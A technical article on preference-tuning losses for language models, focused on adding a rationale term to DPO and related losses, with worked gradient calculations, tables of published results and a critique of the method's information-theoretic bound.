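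In three of the four setups that Fan and colleagues compare on AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beats DPO after the correction for length but has a slightly lower raw win rate. This is consistent with SimPO producing shorter answers of similar quality, rather than better answers in general. A developer whose model has become long-winded after DPO therefore has good reason to try SimPO.

In the tuned results, losses that compare pairs differ by two or three points. Djuhera and colleagues found that the choice of dataset made a larger difference, and Pan and colleagues found the same for the quality of the chosen answers. It makes sense to work on the data first, then tune β and the learning rate, and only then try another loss.

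### Online training and PPO

All five algorithms normally learn from a fixed dataset, while online methods generate and score new answers during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular online method, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GRPO needs no reward model if a program can check the answers.

Li compared both approaches on GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO reached 58.0 per cent, against 54.4 for fine-tuning on correct solutions and 49.1 for DPO in the matching runs. GRPO took about six times as long as fine-tuning. At 0.5 billion parameters, it did slightly worse than DPO and used 46 times as much compute, probably because such a small model rarely finds a correct solution to learn from. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored about the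 same, with 26.6 per cent after GRPO and 26.5 after DPO.

Online training also fails in more ways. Li tested two other versions of GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters. One reached 39.6 per cent, and the other collapsed to 5.2 per cent.

The direct comparisons with PPO are older. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO on summarization, but two larger studies from 2024, by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, found that well-tuned PPO beat DPO. As Li notes, these comparisons cover only two or three algorithms and use models that are now out of date. The theoretical case for PPO is still sound because PPO scores text that the policy generates, whereas DPO doesn't use such text. But that case depends on a reward model that stays accurate as the policy changes, and a developer with a few thousand pairs may not be able to train one.

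### Where DPO stands in current training

Much of the training for mathematics and code now uses reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 showed in 2025 that this method can produce elaborate reasoning without any preference data. DPO is still used alongside it, in the stage that Lambert puts between SFT and reinforcement learning.

The Instruct version of Olmo 3, whose developers published its weights and training data in 2025, went through a DPO stage on roughly 260,000 pairs. Dutulescu and colleagues used that dataset for their comparison. *OffSeeker* trained research agents with DPO in 2026. Both projects are open, so they are limited evidence about the largest commercial models, whose developers seldom disclose their training methods in such detail. DPO is probably still used partly because it needs little compute. Dutulescu and colleagues needed 40 GPU-hours to train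 all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is within reach of a small team.

### Which algorithm to start with

Saving memory is a fairly weak reason to choose a method without a reference model. A frozen copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, while full training with a standard optimiser takes well over 100 GB. DPO and IPO can avoid keeping this copy in memory during training by computing and storing the reference log-probabilities beforehand. Storing them is harder with KTO, which also needs log-probabilities for mismatched prompts and answers. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, switching off the added weights gives the reference model.

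The amount of fine-tuning data also affects the choice. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that most algorithms came within 5 per cent of their best results when the starting model had seen only a tenth of the fine-tuning data. When it had seen less than a twentieth, DPO and IPO generally held up better than the losses without a reference model.

| Situation | Start with | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
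| Preference pairs and a fine-tuned model | DPO, with several values of β between 0.02 and 0.1 | Chosen log-ratios and answer length |
| Reliable pairs, but the margin keeps growing while quality falls | IPO | Mislabelled pairs, which have a large influence |
| Single answers marked good or bad | KTO | The balance of good and bad answers |
| Pairs, and answers that have become too long | SimPO | m/β, and drift from the starting model |
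| Too little memory for a second model | DPO with stored log-probabilities or LoRA, then SimPO | Stored values must come from the exact starting model |
| A pretrained model and time for only one stage | ORPO | Quality below that of separate stages |
| Very little fine-tuning data | DPO or IPO | Whether more fine-tuning would help more than any preference loss |
| Answers that a program can check, and enough computing power | Reinforcement learning on those checks, if the model already solves some of the tasks | Format errors that look like wrong answers |
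| Both checkable tasks and matters of style | DPO, then reinforcement learning | Whether the second stage undoes the first |

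## Adding a rationale term to the loss

The losses in the previous section use only the answers and the label. Rationale-DPO, which Just and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the DPO loss and adds a second loss that trains the policy to explain why the chosen answer was preferred. Its abbreviation, RDPO, is easy to confuse with R-DPO, the length-penalised loss of Park and colleagues, and with rDPO, a variant for noisy labels.

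### From a joint probability to a two-part loss

Let R be the rationale, since r already stands for the reward. Each record now contains two observations, the label and the text of R. The chain rule of probability splits their joint probability into a product:

P(y_w beats y_l, R | x) = P(y_w beats y_l | x) × P(R | x, y_w beats y_l)

The two answers count as given throughout. The chain rule holds for any pair of events, so this step assumes nothing.

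DPO already expresses the probability of the preference as σ(margin), based on the Bradley-Terry model. The other factor is the probability that someone who preferred y_w would give R as the reason. Just and colleagues replace this factor with the probability that the policy assigns to R when it is given both answers and asked why y_w is better.

This replacement is an assumption. DPO can express preferences through the policy because the RLHF objective has a known best policy for every reward. But that objective does not determine how the best policy would explain a preference, and a model could write excellent answers while explaining them badly. The method has an effect only because of this assumption. If a separate network modelled the rationales, it could fit them just as well, and the policy would be exactly the same as after plain DPO.

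Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and Just and colleagues then multiply the second part by a weight γ:

loss = −log σ(margin) + γ × ( −log π_θ(R | x, y_w beats y_l) )

γ would be 1 if it followed from the likelihood alone. Any other value is a practical choice. They used 2, which weights each rationale as if it had occurred twice in the data. In 2008, Zaidan and Eisner had to scale down the rationale part of their model instead, by a factor between 1/300 and 1/50.

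The chain rule also works in the opposite order, with the rationale first and then the preference given the rationale. The preference loss would then have to take the rationale as an input, whereas the margin in rationale-DPO doesn't depend on the rationale. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers models that process images and video as well as text, trains a reward model somewhat like this. The reward model learns to write a critique of each answer and computes the answer's score from both the answer and the critique. Its total loss is the unweighted sum of the critique loss and the scoring loss.

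### One training record

Each record produces three sequences. The Canberra pair gives the following ones, with an invented wording for the explanation prompt.

| Text given to the model | Text whose tokens count | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | DPO, as the chosen answer |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Great question! Australia has so many wonderful cities to explore. […] | DPO, as the rejected answer |
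| A user asked: "What is the capital of Australia?" Answer 1: […] Answer 2: […] Answer 1 is better. Explain why. | Both answers name Canberra, but the second also claims that Sydney used to be the national capital, which is false. The first answers the question and adds nothing untrue. | NLL, times γ |

The answers also appear in the explanation prompt, but only as context. Forgetting to mask them is a serious bug, because an NLL loss on the whole third sequence would train the policy to write the rejected answer. The rationale comes at the end of this sequence, which is the longest, so truncating from the right can remove the only tokens that contribute to its loss.

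The rationale in the table refers to "the first" and "the second" answer. Samples printed by Just and colleagues do the same or refer to the responses "above" and "below", and the chosen answer always seems to come first. Varying the order and changing the wording to match would be safer. Otherwise, the policy can learn to praise whichever answer comes first and ignore the statement about which one won.

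In pseudocode, the change to DPO is small:

```
nll_rationale = -logp_policy[rationale, given explanation_prompt]
loss = -log_sigmoid(margin) + gamma * nll_rationale
```

Most of the work in adding a rationale term is in the data loading. Just and colleagues extended the library *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, in which a developer adds a new loss by overwriting a single function. In the library's example, that function receives four sets of log-probabilities, for the preferred and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference model. The rationale's log-probability comes from a different prompt, so the loader has to supply a third sequence. TRL, another common library, can combine several losses with separate weights, but according to its *dpo trainer* documentation, the supervised option adds an NLL term only on the preferred answers, which is a different method from adding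 one on the rationale.

### How the term can reach the answers

After training, the model answers ordinary prompts without the explanation prompt and without writing a rationale, so running it takes no more compute than running a DPO model. The rationale term doesn't contain the probability of any answer to the plain prompt. It can change those answers only because the same parameters produce both answers and rationales.

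Predicting rationales is only loosely connected to learning the preferences. To predict that a rationale will mention a false claim about Sydney, the policy has to represent the claim as false, and the same representation could make it less likely to write such claims. But the policy can also reduce the rationale loss by learning stock phrases such as "clear and concise", which fit many pairs. It may also just imitate the rationales' style, since the term is supervised training on short, direct prose. Models trained this way did write much shorter answers. A falling rationale loss is therefore no evidence that the policy has learned the preferences better. One way to look for a connection with little compute is to update a checkpoint a few dozen times with the rationale loss alone and see whether the margin on held-out pairs changes.

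Other methods connect the reason to the judgment more tightly. In Zaidan and Eisner's model, the part that predicted highlights had to use the classifier's word weights. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) similarly constrains reward models that compare paths or other courses of action. It splits the reward into a component along the direction of the stated reason, such as "avoids collisions", and a component at right angles to it. One loss trains the component along the reason to account for the preference, and another keeps the other component about equal for both options. A regularising term applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to the total reward. This design prevents a model from fitting the reason and then ranking the options by something else.

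*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for reasoning tasks, also adds a weighted supervised term to its main loss, which is a reinforcement learning loss. The supervised term directly raises the probability of answers that the model wrote with the help of a rationale and that passed a reward check. It trains the model to give these answers to the original prompt, because training on the prompt with the rationale would teach the model to rely on rationales it won't have later.

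*PALMs* (2026) raises a more basic objection to including rationales in the loss. It trains models to predict the preferences of a country's population and places a rationale before each answer, but leaves the rationale's tokens out of the DPO loss. It argues that several rationales are equally plausible for any one preference, so a model trained to reproduce one of them would overfit to an arbitrary explanation. This is a fair worry about rationale-DPO, where each record has a single rationale. The risk is smaller when every rationale appears once, since the policy then learns what explanations of many different pairs have in common, but it grows with repeated passes. Just and colleagues found no benefit from a second or third epoch. A drawback of masking the rationale is that the *PALMs* models write one before answering, yet neither of their two training stages directly trains them to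 do so.

The rationale term also does little to prevent likelihood displacement, because it does not penalize a drop in the chosen answer's probability. Developers who add rationales still have to monitor the chosen log-ratios.

### The added cost

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, the answers have 300 and 150, the explanation instruction has 50 and the rationale has 80. DPO runs 650 tokens through the policy for this pair. The third sequence repeats the prompt and both answers and includes the instruction and rationale, so it adds 680 more.

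A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. If the developer has stored the reference log-probabilities, the rationale term about doubles the computation per update. If the reference model runs during training instead, the increase is closer to 80 per cent, because the rationale term doesn't use the reference model. The longest sequence also grows from 400 to 680 tokens, which raises peak memory.

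Just and colleagues concede that rationales can increase computing time, but respond that the model needs fewer pairs. With these lengths, training would have to use half as many pairs to match the computation needed without rationales. The stronger argument is that fewer pairs require fewer labels, which often cost more than computation when people supply them.

### Summing or averaging the rationale loss

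The same γ can give the rationale term very different weight depending on whether the software sums the NLL over tokens or averages it. Suppose a rationale has 80 tokens, a realistic length given that the shorter kind printed by Just and colleagues runs to about 45 to 70 words. If the policy gives each token a typical probability of 30 per cent, the loss per token is 1.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The NLL is then 96 if summed and 1.2 if averaged.

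In the worked example for the Canberra pair, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, the DPO loss was 0.474. With γ = 2, the rationale term adds 192 if it is summed over the rationale's 80 tokens, or 2.4 if it is averaged. These absolute values matter less than the gradient, which is more usefully compared per token. Each answer token's log-probability has a gradient weight of 0.038, while each rationale token's has a weight of 2 with summing or 2/80 = 0.025 with averaging.

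| γ = 2, 80-token rationale | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the rationale term | 192 | 2.4 |
| Gradient weight of a rationale token | 2 | 0.025 |
| Relative to an answer token before training | 40 times | half |
| Relative to an answer token at a margin of 0.5 | 53 times | two thirds |
| Relative to an answer token at a margin of 5 | 3,000 times | 37 times |

With summing, the run is mostly supervised training on rationales, with some preference training added. With averaging, the two parts start out reasonably balanced. In both cases the balance shifts towards the rationales during the run, because DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, while γ stays fixed. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* indexes the weight of its supervised term by time, so the weight can change during training. A developer could similarly lower γ during the run.

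These ratios are only a rough guide to how strongly each term moves the parameters. A token that the policy already predicts with near certainty contributes almost no gradient, whatever its weight. Where the chosen and rejected answers overlap, their gradients also partly cancel.

The published formula contains the log-probability of the whole rationale, which implies a sum over tokens, but the code may still average. Anyone who reuses the paper's repository should check which it does before copying the paper's value of γ. The first logged value of the unweighted rationale loss will be near 1 if the code averages and near 100 if it sums.

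An averaged loss with γ = 2 gives an 80-token rationale the same weight as a summed loss with γ = 1/40. The summed-loss weight is close to the range Zaidan and Eisner arrived at, probably because each record has dozens of rationale tokens but only one label.

### Testing γ from 1 to 10

Just and colleagues trained three models with 7 billion parameters on the Orca dataset of preference pairs, using six values of γ and two kinds of rationale. General rationales give a high-level reason, and detailed ones refer to specific points in the answers. GPT-4o compared each model's answers to 512 test prompts against those of a model trained with plain DPO. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

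| γ | Mistral-7B-v0.1, general | Mistral-7B-v0.1, detailed | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, general | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, detailed | Zephyr-7B-Beta, general | Zephyr-7B-Beta, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 64 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 61 | 66 | 62 | 56 | 55 | 49 |
| 2 | 63 | 63 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 51 |
| 2.5 | 61 | 61 | 55 | 60 | 57 | 51 |
| 3 | 62 | 60 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
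| 10 | 60 | 62 | 56 | 59 | 57 | 51 |

The weight γ makes hardly any difference to the win rate. Averaged over the six columns, the win rate is 57.2 per cent at γ = 1 and 57.5 at γ = 10, and it ranges from 56.8 to 58.2 for the values in between. Just and colleagues put the error of each figure below 3 points, but with 512 prompts a 95 per cent interval would be wider, about 4 points in each direction. The 62 for Mistral-7B-Instruct at γ = 1.5 and the 66 for Mistral-7B-v0.1 are most likely due to chance, so there is no reason to treat 1.5 as the best setting.

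The choice of model and rationale mattered more. Detailed rationales gave Zephyr no advantage over DPO at any weight, while general ones helped it about as much as they helped Mistral-7B-Instruct. Zephyr's developers had already trained it with DPO on another dataset, which may have left less to gain. But this wouldn't explain why the general rationales still helped.

A tenfold change in the loss weight γ has no visible effect, which is odd. Either the method is robust, or something in the training makes all these values of γ nearly equivalent.

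### Whether the optimiser hides γ

The obvious candidate is the optimiser. In plain gradient descent, a loss ten times as large produces steps ten times as large. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, instead computes each parameter's step as

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. If every gradient grows tenfold, so do m and √v, and the step stays the same. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO, also divides by a running average of this kind. If the rationale term supplies nearly the whole gradient, then raising γ from 1 to 10 multiplies nearly the whole gradient by ten, and the optimiser cancels the change.

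Research on training one network for several tasks supports part of this idea. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that, for this reason, scaling a task's gradients is ineffective when the task has its own Adam optimiser. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) tested this in a toy experiment with two tasks. Under Adam, rescaling the losses did not change the updates to the parts of the network that served a single task. It also did not change the updates to the shared part when each task had a separate optimiser.

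Rationale-DPO normally has one optimiser, and both losses train the same parameters. In that case only a common factor cancels, and the ratio between the two terms still counts. What happens to each part of the step is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, their lengths are in proportion to the token weights above (at a margin of 0.5), and the optimiser always takes a step of length 1. The step then has these components in the two directions:

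| γ | Summed: preference | Summed: rationale | Averaged: preference | Averaged: rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

With a summed loss, the conjecture is half right. Between γ = 1 and γ = 10, the optimiser cancels the effect of γ on the rationale component, which doesn't change, and the preference component shrinks to a tenth instead. If the paper's code sums the loss, the flat win rates would mean that cutting the preference signal by 90 per cent did no damage, and that most of the advantage over DPO comes from supervised training on rationales. If the code averages the loss, both components change a great deal over the tested range, and the flat results would show that the method tolerates different weights.

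The published runs cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they all use γ of at least 1. At γ = 0 the method is plain DPO, so its win rate against DPO is 50 per cent apart from noise. For Mistral-7B-v0.1, the win rate must rise from there to about 62 per cent somewhere between γ = 0 and γ = 1, and runs at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 would show where. If the win rate has already reached its plateau at 0.1, the rationale term probably dominates in all the published runs. A peak between 0 and 1 would be the best sign for the method, because it would mean that the two losses together achieve more than the rationale loss does when it dominates.

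The sweep should also include the other extreme, a run with the rationale loss and no preference loss. If that model does as well against DPO as the full method does, the preference pairs contributed little beyond serving as the material that the rationales explain.

A developer can also measure the balance by computing the gradients of the two losses separately on a few batches and comparing their lengths. *MTAdam* (2020) builds this comparison into the optimiser, keeping separate running averages for each loss term and rescaling every gradient to about the size of the first term's. If the preference loss is the first term, the rationale gradient would shrink with the preference gradient as the margin grows. But for an 8-billion-parameter model, a second pair of running averages takes another 64 GB at four bytes per number. Lowering γ during the run approximates the same effect without the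 extra memory.

### Carrying the term to ORPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO

The recipe has the same form for any preference loss:

loss = preference loss, unchanged + γ × NLL of the rationale

Just and colleagues write that similar extensions are possible for other variants of DPO, but besides DPO they tested only ORPO. The rest of the table below follows from the formulas. It assumes 200-token answers with a typical probability of 60 per cent per token, an 80-token rationale, γ = 2 and a policy at the start of preference training. The ORPO row gives the weight for the chosen answer.

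| Preference loss | Weight of an answer token | Rationale token relative to it, summed | Averaged | Tested by Just and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 40 times | 0.5 times | Yes |
| ORPO, λ = 1 | 0.011 | 180 times | 2.2 times | Yes |
| SimPO, β = 2, m = 1 | 0.007 | 270 times | 3.4 times | No |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 times | 0.0025 times | No |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | 0.025 | 80 times | 1 time | No |

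A value of γ that works with one loss can be wrong by orders of magnitude with another.

**ORPO.** The combined loss adds the NLL of the rationale to ORPO's two terms, the NLL of the chosen answer and the odds-ratio term. Just and colleagues used γ = 10 and skipped the separate fine-tuning stage, as ORPO allows. The resulting model won more comparisons against plain ORPO than it lost. ORPO averages over answer tokens, as does the code of EasyDeL, an open training library. With γ = 10, each rationale token therefore weighs about 11 times as much as a token of the chosen answer if the rationale loss is averaged, and nearly 900 times as much if it is summed. They published no range of γ for ORPO, so it isn't known whether 10 was necessary.

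**SimPO.** Since SimPO averages the answers' log-probabilities, it makes sense to average the rationale's as well. The weights then add up to about 1.5 for each answer and to γ for the rationale, so a γ near 1 is a natural first try. SimPO has no reference model to limit drift, and the rationale term adds another source of drift, so the policy needs closer monitoring than in plain SimPO. In PyTorch's SimPO code, `gamma` is the target margin m, typically between just above 0 and 1.5, so the rationale weight needs a different name in the configuration file.

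The likelihood argument for γ = 1 no longer strictly holds for SimPO, because the probabilities its formula gives to the two possible preferences don't add up to 1. With a margin of m = 1 and two equally good answers, each answer has a probability of σ(−1) = 0.27 of being preferred, for a total of only 0.54.

**IPO.** The argument fails here because IPO's loss is a squared distance from a target, not the negative logarithm of the probability of a choice. The rationale term is therefore a second task. The balance between the two terms also changes much more during training than in DPO. Before training, an answer token has a weight of 10, so a rationale with γ = 2 has little effect if the software averages the loss over the rationale's tokens. Once the log-ratios differ by the target of 5, the answer tokens have zero weight and only the rationale produces a gradient. If the rationale updates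 move the difference away from the target, the squared loss pushes it back. No fixed γ keeps the two terms balanced throughout training, and a developer who wants to add rationales to IPO should choose γ by measuring gradients partway through.

**KTO.** The loss for KTO can stay as it is, but each rationale has to explain a single answer instead of comparing two, because Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *KTO* for records with only one answer. The explanation prompt has to show that answer with its mark and ask for the reason. For the rambling Canberra answer, marked bad, the rationale could be "It names the right city, but it also claims that Sydney was once the national capital, which is false."

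Just and colleagues leave this extension to future work and point out that UltraFeedback already contains written feedback on single answers. *MM-RLHF* also provides suitable critiques, with a separate one for each answer in a pair.

A rationale term would weaken KTO's protection against wrong labels, because the NLL loss still trains the policy on rationales for answers whose log-ratio strongly contradicts their label. If someone has labeled a correct answer as bad, a model asked to explain the label will usually invent a fault, and the policy then trains on that explanation at the full weight γ. It would make sense to drop the rationale when the log-ratio strongly contradicts the label, or to scale its weight down together with the answer's.

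## Producing rationales and checking that they carry information

The rationale term trains the policy on every rationale, true or false. A developer who uses it therefore needs a way to produce rationales for thousands of pairs and a way to discard the ones that are empty or false.

### From a pair to a rationale

The developer first chooses who or what will write the rationales. The cheapest option is the model about to be trained, which Just et al. used for most of their runs. A larger model may notice errors that the model being trained would miss. Human labelers cost the most, but only a labeler who notes the reason while choosing between responses can report what decided the choice.

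The model that writes the rationales receives the prompt, both answers and the label, and has to explain why the chosen answer is better. Just and colleagues used separate instructions for general and detailed rationales. The rationale about Canberra and Sydney is detailed. A general one might read, "The first answer is accurate and direct. The second is long-winded and contains an error."

The developer then filters the rationales and stores those that pass with their pairs. Each record should also contain the order in which the writer saw the answers, because a rationale that refers to "the second" answer is ambiguous without it. If a rationale fails the filter, the developer can keep the pair and set γ to zero for that record, which trains on the preference alone.

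Samples printed by Just and colleagues show why filtering is necessary. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 wrote two rationales for each of three pairs, paraphrased here.

| Task | General rationale | Detailed rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a sentence into triplets of subject, predicate and object | The chosen answer gives only the triplets, while the other adds an explanation nobody asked for | The chosen answer puts subject, predicate and object in the standard order |
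| Work out what James pays his cast per episode | The chosen answer calculates the total, while the other includes unnecessary details | The chosen answer finds $60,000 for minor characters and $225,000 for major ones, and adds them up to $285,000 |
| Answer a question about hormones and the kidneys | The chosen answer names the kidneys directly, while the other goes into excessive detail | The chosen answer names hormones such as renin, while the other doesn't say which hormones the kidneys secrete |

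In the kidney example, one rationale praises the chosen answer for leaving details out and the other for including them, so at most one can be describing the two answers correctly. The detailed rationales for the first two tasks never mention the rejected answer, so they explain why the chosen answer is good but not why it is better. The one about James's cast also ends by calling its own explanation clear and concise, apparently because the model confused the instruction with the task.

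### Measuring the information in bits

Just and colleagues support their method with an argument from information theory. They reduce each rationale to which of the two answers it supports, and ask how much this reveals about the label.

Let p be the probability that the first answer wins, judged from the prompt and the answers alone. The uncertainty about the label, its entropy, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

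This is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely to win and 0 when the outcome is certain. Let q be the probability that the rationale supports the answer that won. (Just and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with DPO's β.) The information that the rationale adds is the uncertainty before reading it minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

I = H(p) − P(supports first) × H(p₁) − P(supports second) × H(p₂)

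Here p₁ is the probability that the first answer won, given a rationale that supports it, and p₂ is the same probability given a rationale that supports the second answer.

If p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the initial uncertainty is H(0.6) = 0.97 bits. A rationale supports the first answer with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, in which case the first answer won with probability 0.54/0.58 = 0.93, leaving 0.36 bits of uncertainty. It supports the second answer with probability 0.42, in which case the first answer won with probability 0.06/0.42 = 0.14, leaving 0.59 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.58 × 0.36 + 0.42 × 0.59 = 0.46 bits, so the rationale supplies 0.97 − 0.46 = 0.51 bits, a little over half of the initial uncertainty.

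| Probability p from the answers alone | Uncertainty (bits) | Information at q = 0.7 | At q = 0.9 | At q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

A rationale's value falls steeply as it becomes less reliable. A rationale that points to the better response 70 per cent of the time adds less than a quarter as much as one that does so 90 per cent of the time.

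Just and colleagues conclude that rationales help most when a model that sees only the answers tends to be overconfident. The formula doesn't quite support this, because it contains the true probability p but not the model's estimate of it. It does imply that rationales are most informative for close pairs, where the answers alone leave it uncertain which one is preferred.

### What a writer who knows the label can add

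A model that is given the preference label will nearly always generate a rationale that favors the winning answer. This puts q close to 1, where the formula gives its maximum, but the sentence "The first answer is better" would reach the same maximum. In both cases the information only repeats the label, which the training record already contains.

Such a writer has no access to the labeler and works only from the prompt, the answers, the label and what it learned in training. It therefore cannot supply new evidence about which answer won, but it can supply two other things.

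One kind of information a rationale can carry is knowledge the policy lacks. For example, a rationale stating that Sydney was never the national capital can teach this to a policy that is uncertain about Australian history. This requires a writer with more knowledge than the policy.

The other is emphasis, such as the Canberra rationale's focus on accuracy instead of length or tone. This can help even a policy that writes its own rationales, if it can recognise an error when comparing two answers but still makes that error when writing one. However, the rationale's writer may emphasise the wrong feature. If the labeler disliked the chatter and never noticed the claim about Sydney, a rationale about accuracy describes the answers correctly but gives the wrong reason for the choice.

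*Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026), a project by the Chinese video company Kuaishou, warns that a model shown only what people chose may produce plausible reasons after the fact that have no basis in what those people would say. The paper gives this as one reason to collect explanations from viewers.

A wrong label makes the problem worse, because the rationale writer will usually defend it. If someone had marked the rambling Canberra answer as chosen, the writer could praise its historical context, and the policy would learn a general argument for answers of that kind.

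### The bound on generalisation

The second part of the theoretical argument concerns the number of pairs a model needs. Just and colleagues compare two models that predict the label. One sees the prompt, the answers and the rationale, and the other sees only the prompt and the answers. For each, they bound the generalisation error, which is the gap between the average loss on the training data and the average loss on new data of the same kind:

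with rationales: gap ≤ √( (2σ²/n) × [ I(θ; Z) + δ + η ] )

without rationales: gap ≤ √( (2σ²/n) × [ I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z) ] )

Here n is the number of pairs, σ measures how widely the loss varies, Z is the labels, S is the prompts and answers, and θ is the trained parameters. I(θ; Z) is the information the parameters contain about the labels, and I(θ; S | Z) is the information they contain about the prompts and answers once the labels are known. The constant δ is an upper bound on I(θ; S | Z) for a model trained with rationales, and η is an upper bound on H(R | Z), the uncertainty about the rationale R that remains once the label is known.

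The idea is that a model trained without rationales has to learn many details of the answers to find out what decides the preference, and some of those details are accidental. A model trained with rationales can ignore the accidental ones. Its bound is lower if δ + η is smaller than I(θ; S | Z).

The weak point is the condition that η be small, which requires the yes-or-no label to almost determine the rationale, as if there were one standard text for each outcome. Just and colleagues trained on up to 12,000 pairs. If there were only 12,000 possible rationales, all equally likely, the uncertainty about which one belongs to a given pair would be log₂ 12,000 ≈ 13.6 bits. The label can remove at most 1 bit, so η would be at least 12.6 bits, or 8.7 nats, the unit used in the bound.

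The proof also needs this quantity for the whole training set, not for a single record. With n independent pairs it is n times as large, which cancels the division by n. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ can be set to 0.5, and the bound is then at least √(2 × 0.25 × 8.7) = 2.1, however many pairs the developer collects. The bound is true but uninformative, because two losses between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1.

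A tighter version could replace η with the amount of information the parameters retain about the rationales. That amount might be much smaller than η, but it would have to be measured. Even then, comparing the upper limits on two models' errors wouldn't show which model has the smaller error.

The theorem also describes a different model from the one rationale-DPO produces. The theorem's model takes the rationale as input and predicts which of two answers is preferred, whereas the trained policy writes an answer to a prompt without a rationale.

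Just and colleagues describe irrelevant rationales as a case of large η, and they take the poor results from these rationales as experimental support for the theory. But shuffling the rationales among the pairs leaves the collection of texts unchanged and raises H(R | Z) by at most 1 bit, since the label can reveal no more than that. Shuffling destroys the connection between the rationale and the label, and the quantity that measures this connection does not appear in the bound. The experimental results therefore have to be judged separately from the theory.

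### General, detailed, shuffled and reversed rationales

These experiments used the Orca pairs and, unless noted otherwise, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

With general rationales, the policy needed slightly fewer pairs than with detailed ones to reach a high win rate against the fine-tuned starting model. With either kind, a policy trained on 3,000 pairs won over 57 per cent of comparisons against a DPO model trained on 11,000. Just and colleagues suggest that the policy learns faster from general rationales because they repeat the same few qualities, such as clarity, conciseness and directness, which it can quickly apply to other prompts. That may be right, but the judge was also instructed to favour the more concise answer, which alone could give rationales that praise conciseness an advantage. And if the printed samples are typical, many of the detailed rationales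 didn't compare the two responses.

To test the effect of bad rationales, the team shuffled the detailed rationales so that each pair received one written for another pair, and rewrote the general rationales to mean the opposite. They then compared policies trained on the altered rationales with policies trained on the originals.

| Damage | Wins for the damaged version | Wins for the original |
|---|---|---|
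| Shuffled (detailed rationales) | under 1% | 99% |
| Reversed (general rationales) | 10% | 87% |

Shuffled rationales did not work nearly as well as the originals, which shows that the content of the rationales matters and that the benefit does not come only from extra training on fluent prose about answers.

Neither run compared its policies with plain DPO, so the runs don't show directly whether bad rationales are worse than none. An indirect estimate suggests they are. Policies trained with good rationales beat plain DPO in roughly 60 per cent of comparisons, so a policy as good as plain DPO should beat them in about 40 per cent. The policies trained with damaged rationales won far less often. But win rates against one policy don't always predict win rates against another, and a direct comparison would have been easy to run.

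Shuffling the rationales was also an extreme way to damage them. The policy might see a question about kidneys and have to produce a text about football grounds. This trains it to ignore its prompt, which could ruin its answers without teaching it anything false about preferences. A real set of generated rationales is more likely to be mostly good, with a minority that are vague or mistaken. Developers could use a run with 5 or 20 per cent bad rationales to judge how strict a filter needs to be, but nobody has published one.

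The last experiment varied which model wrote the rationales. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-Mini, which has under 4 billion parameters, each wrote rationales for the Orca pairs, and the team trained the first two models on each of the three sets. Every combination beat plain DPO, and each trained model did slightly better with rationales written by the model it started from.

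A model trained on rationales it wrote itself gains no outside knowledge from them, so the improvement in those runs must come from the emphasis or style of the text. This is encouraging for developers without access to a large model. Larger models may still write more useful rationales, since all three that wrote them here were small. When Hsieh and colleagues trained small models on rationales for classification tasks, rationales from the larger of two models gave better results.

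### Reasons written by people

Public preference datasets long lacked people's reasons for their choices. NVIDIA released what it believes to be the first open, general-purpose dataset that includes them, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024). Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie, and explained their choice in free text. Their guidelines put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity.

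In one of the published examples, the task is to write a list of four items marked with lower-case letters starting from D. The annotator writes that the second response used capital letters and also got the facts about respiration wrong. Anyone can check both claims against the text. For another pair, two descriptions of photosynthesis, the reason given is mostly that the first has better style and formatting.

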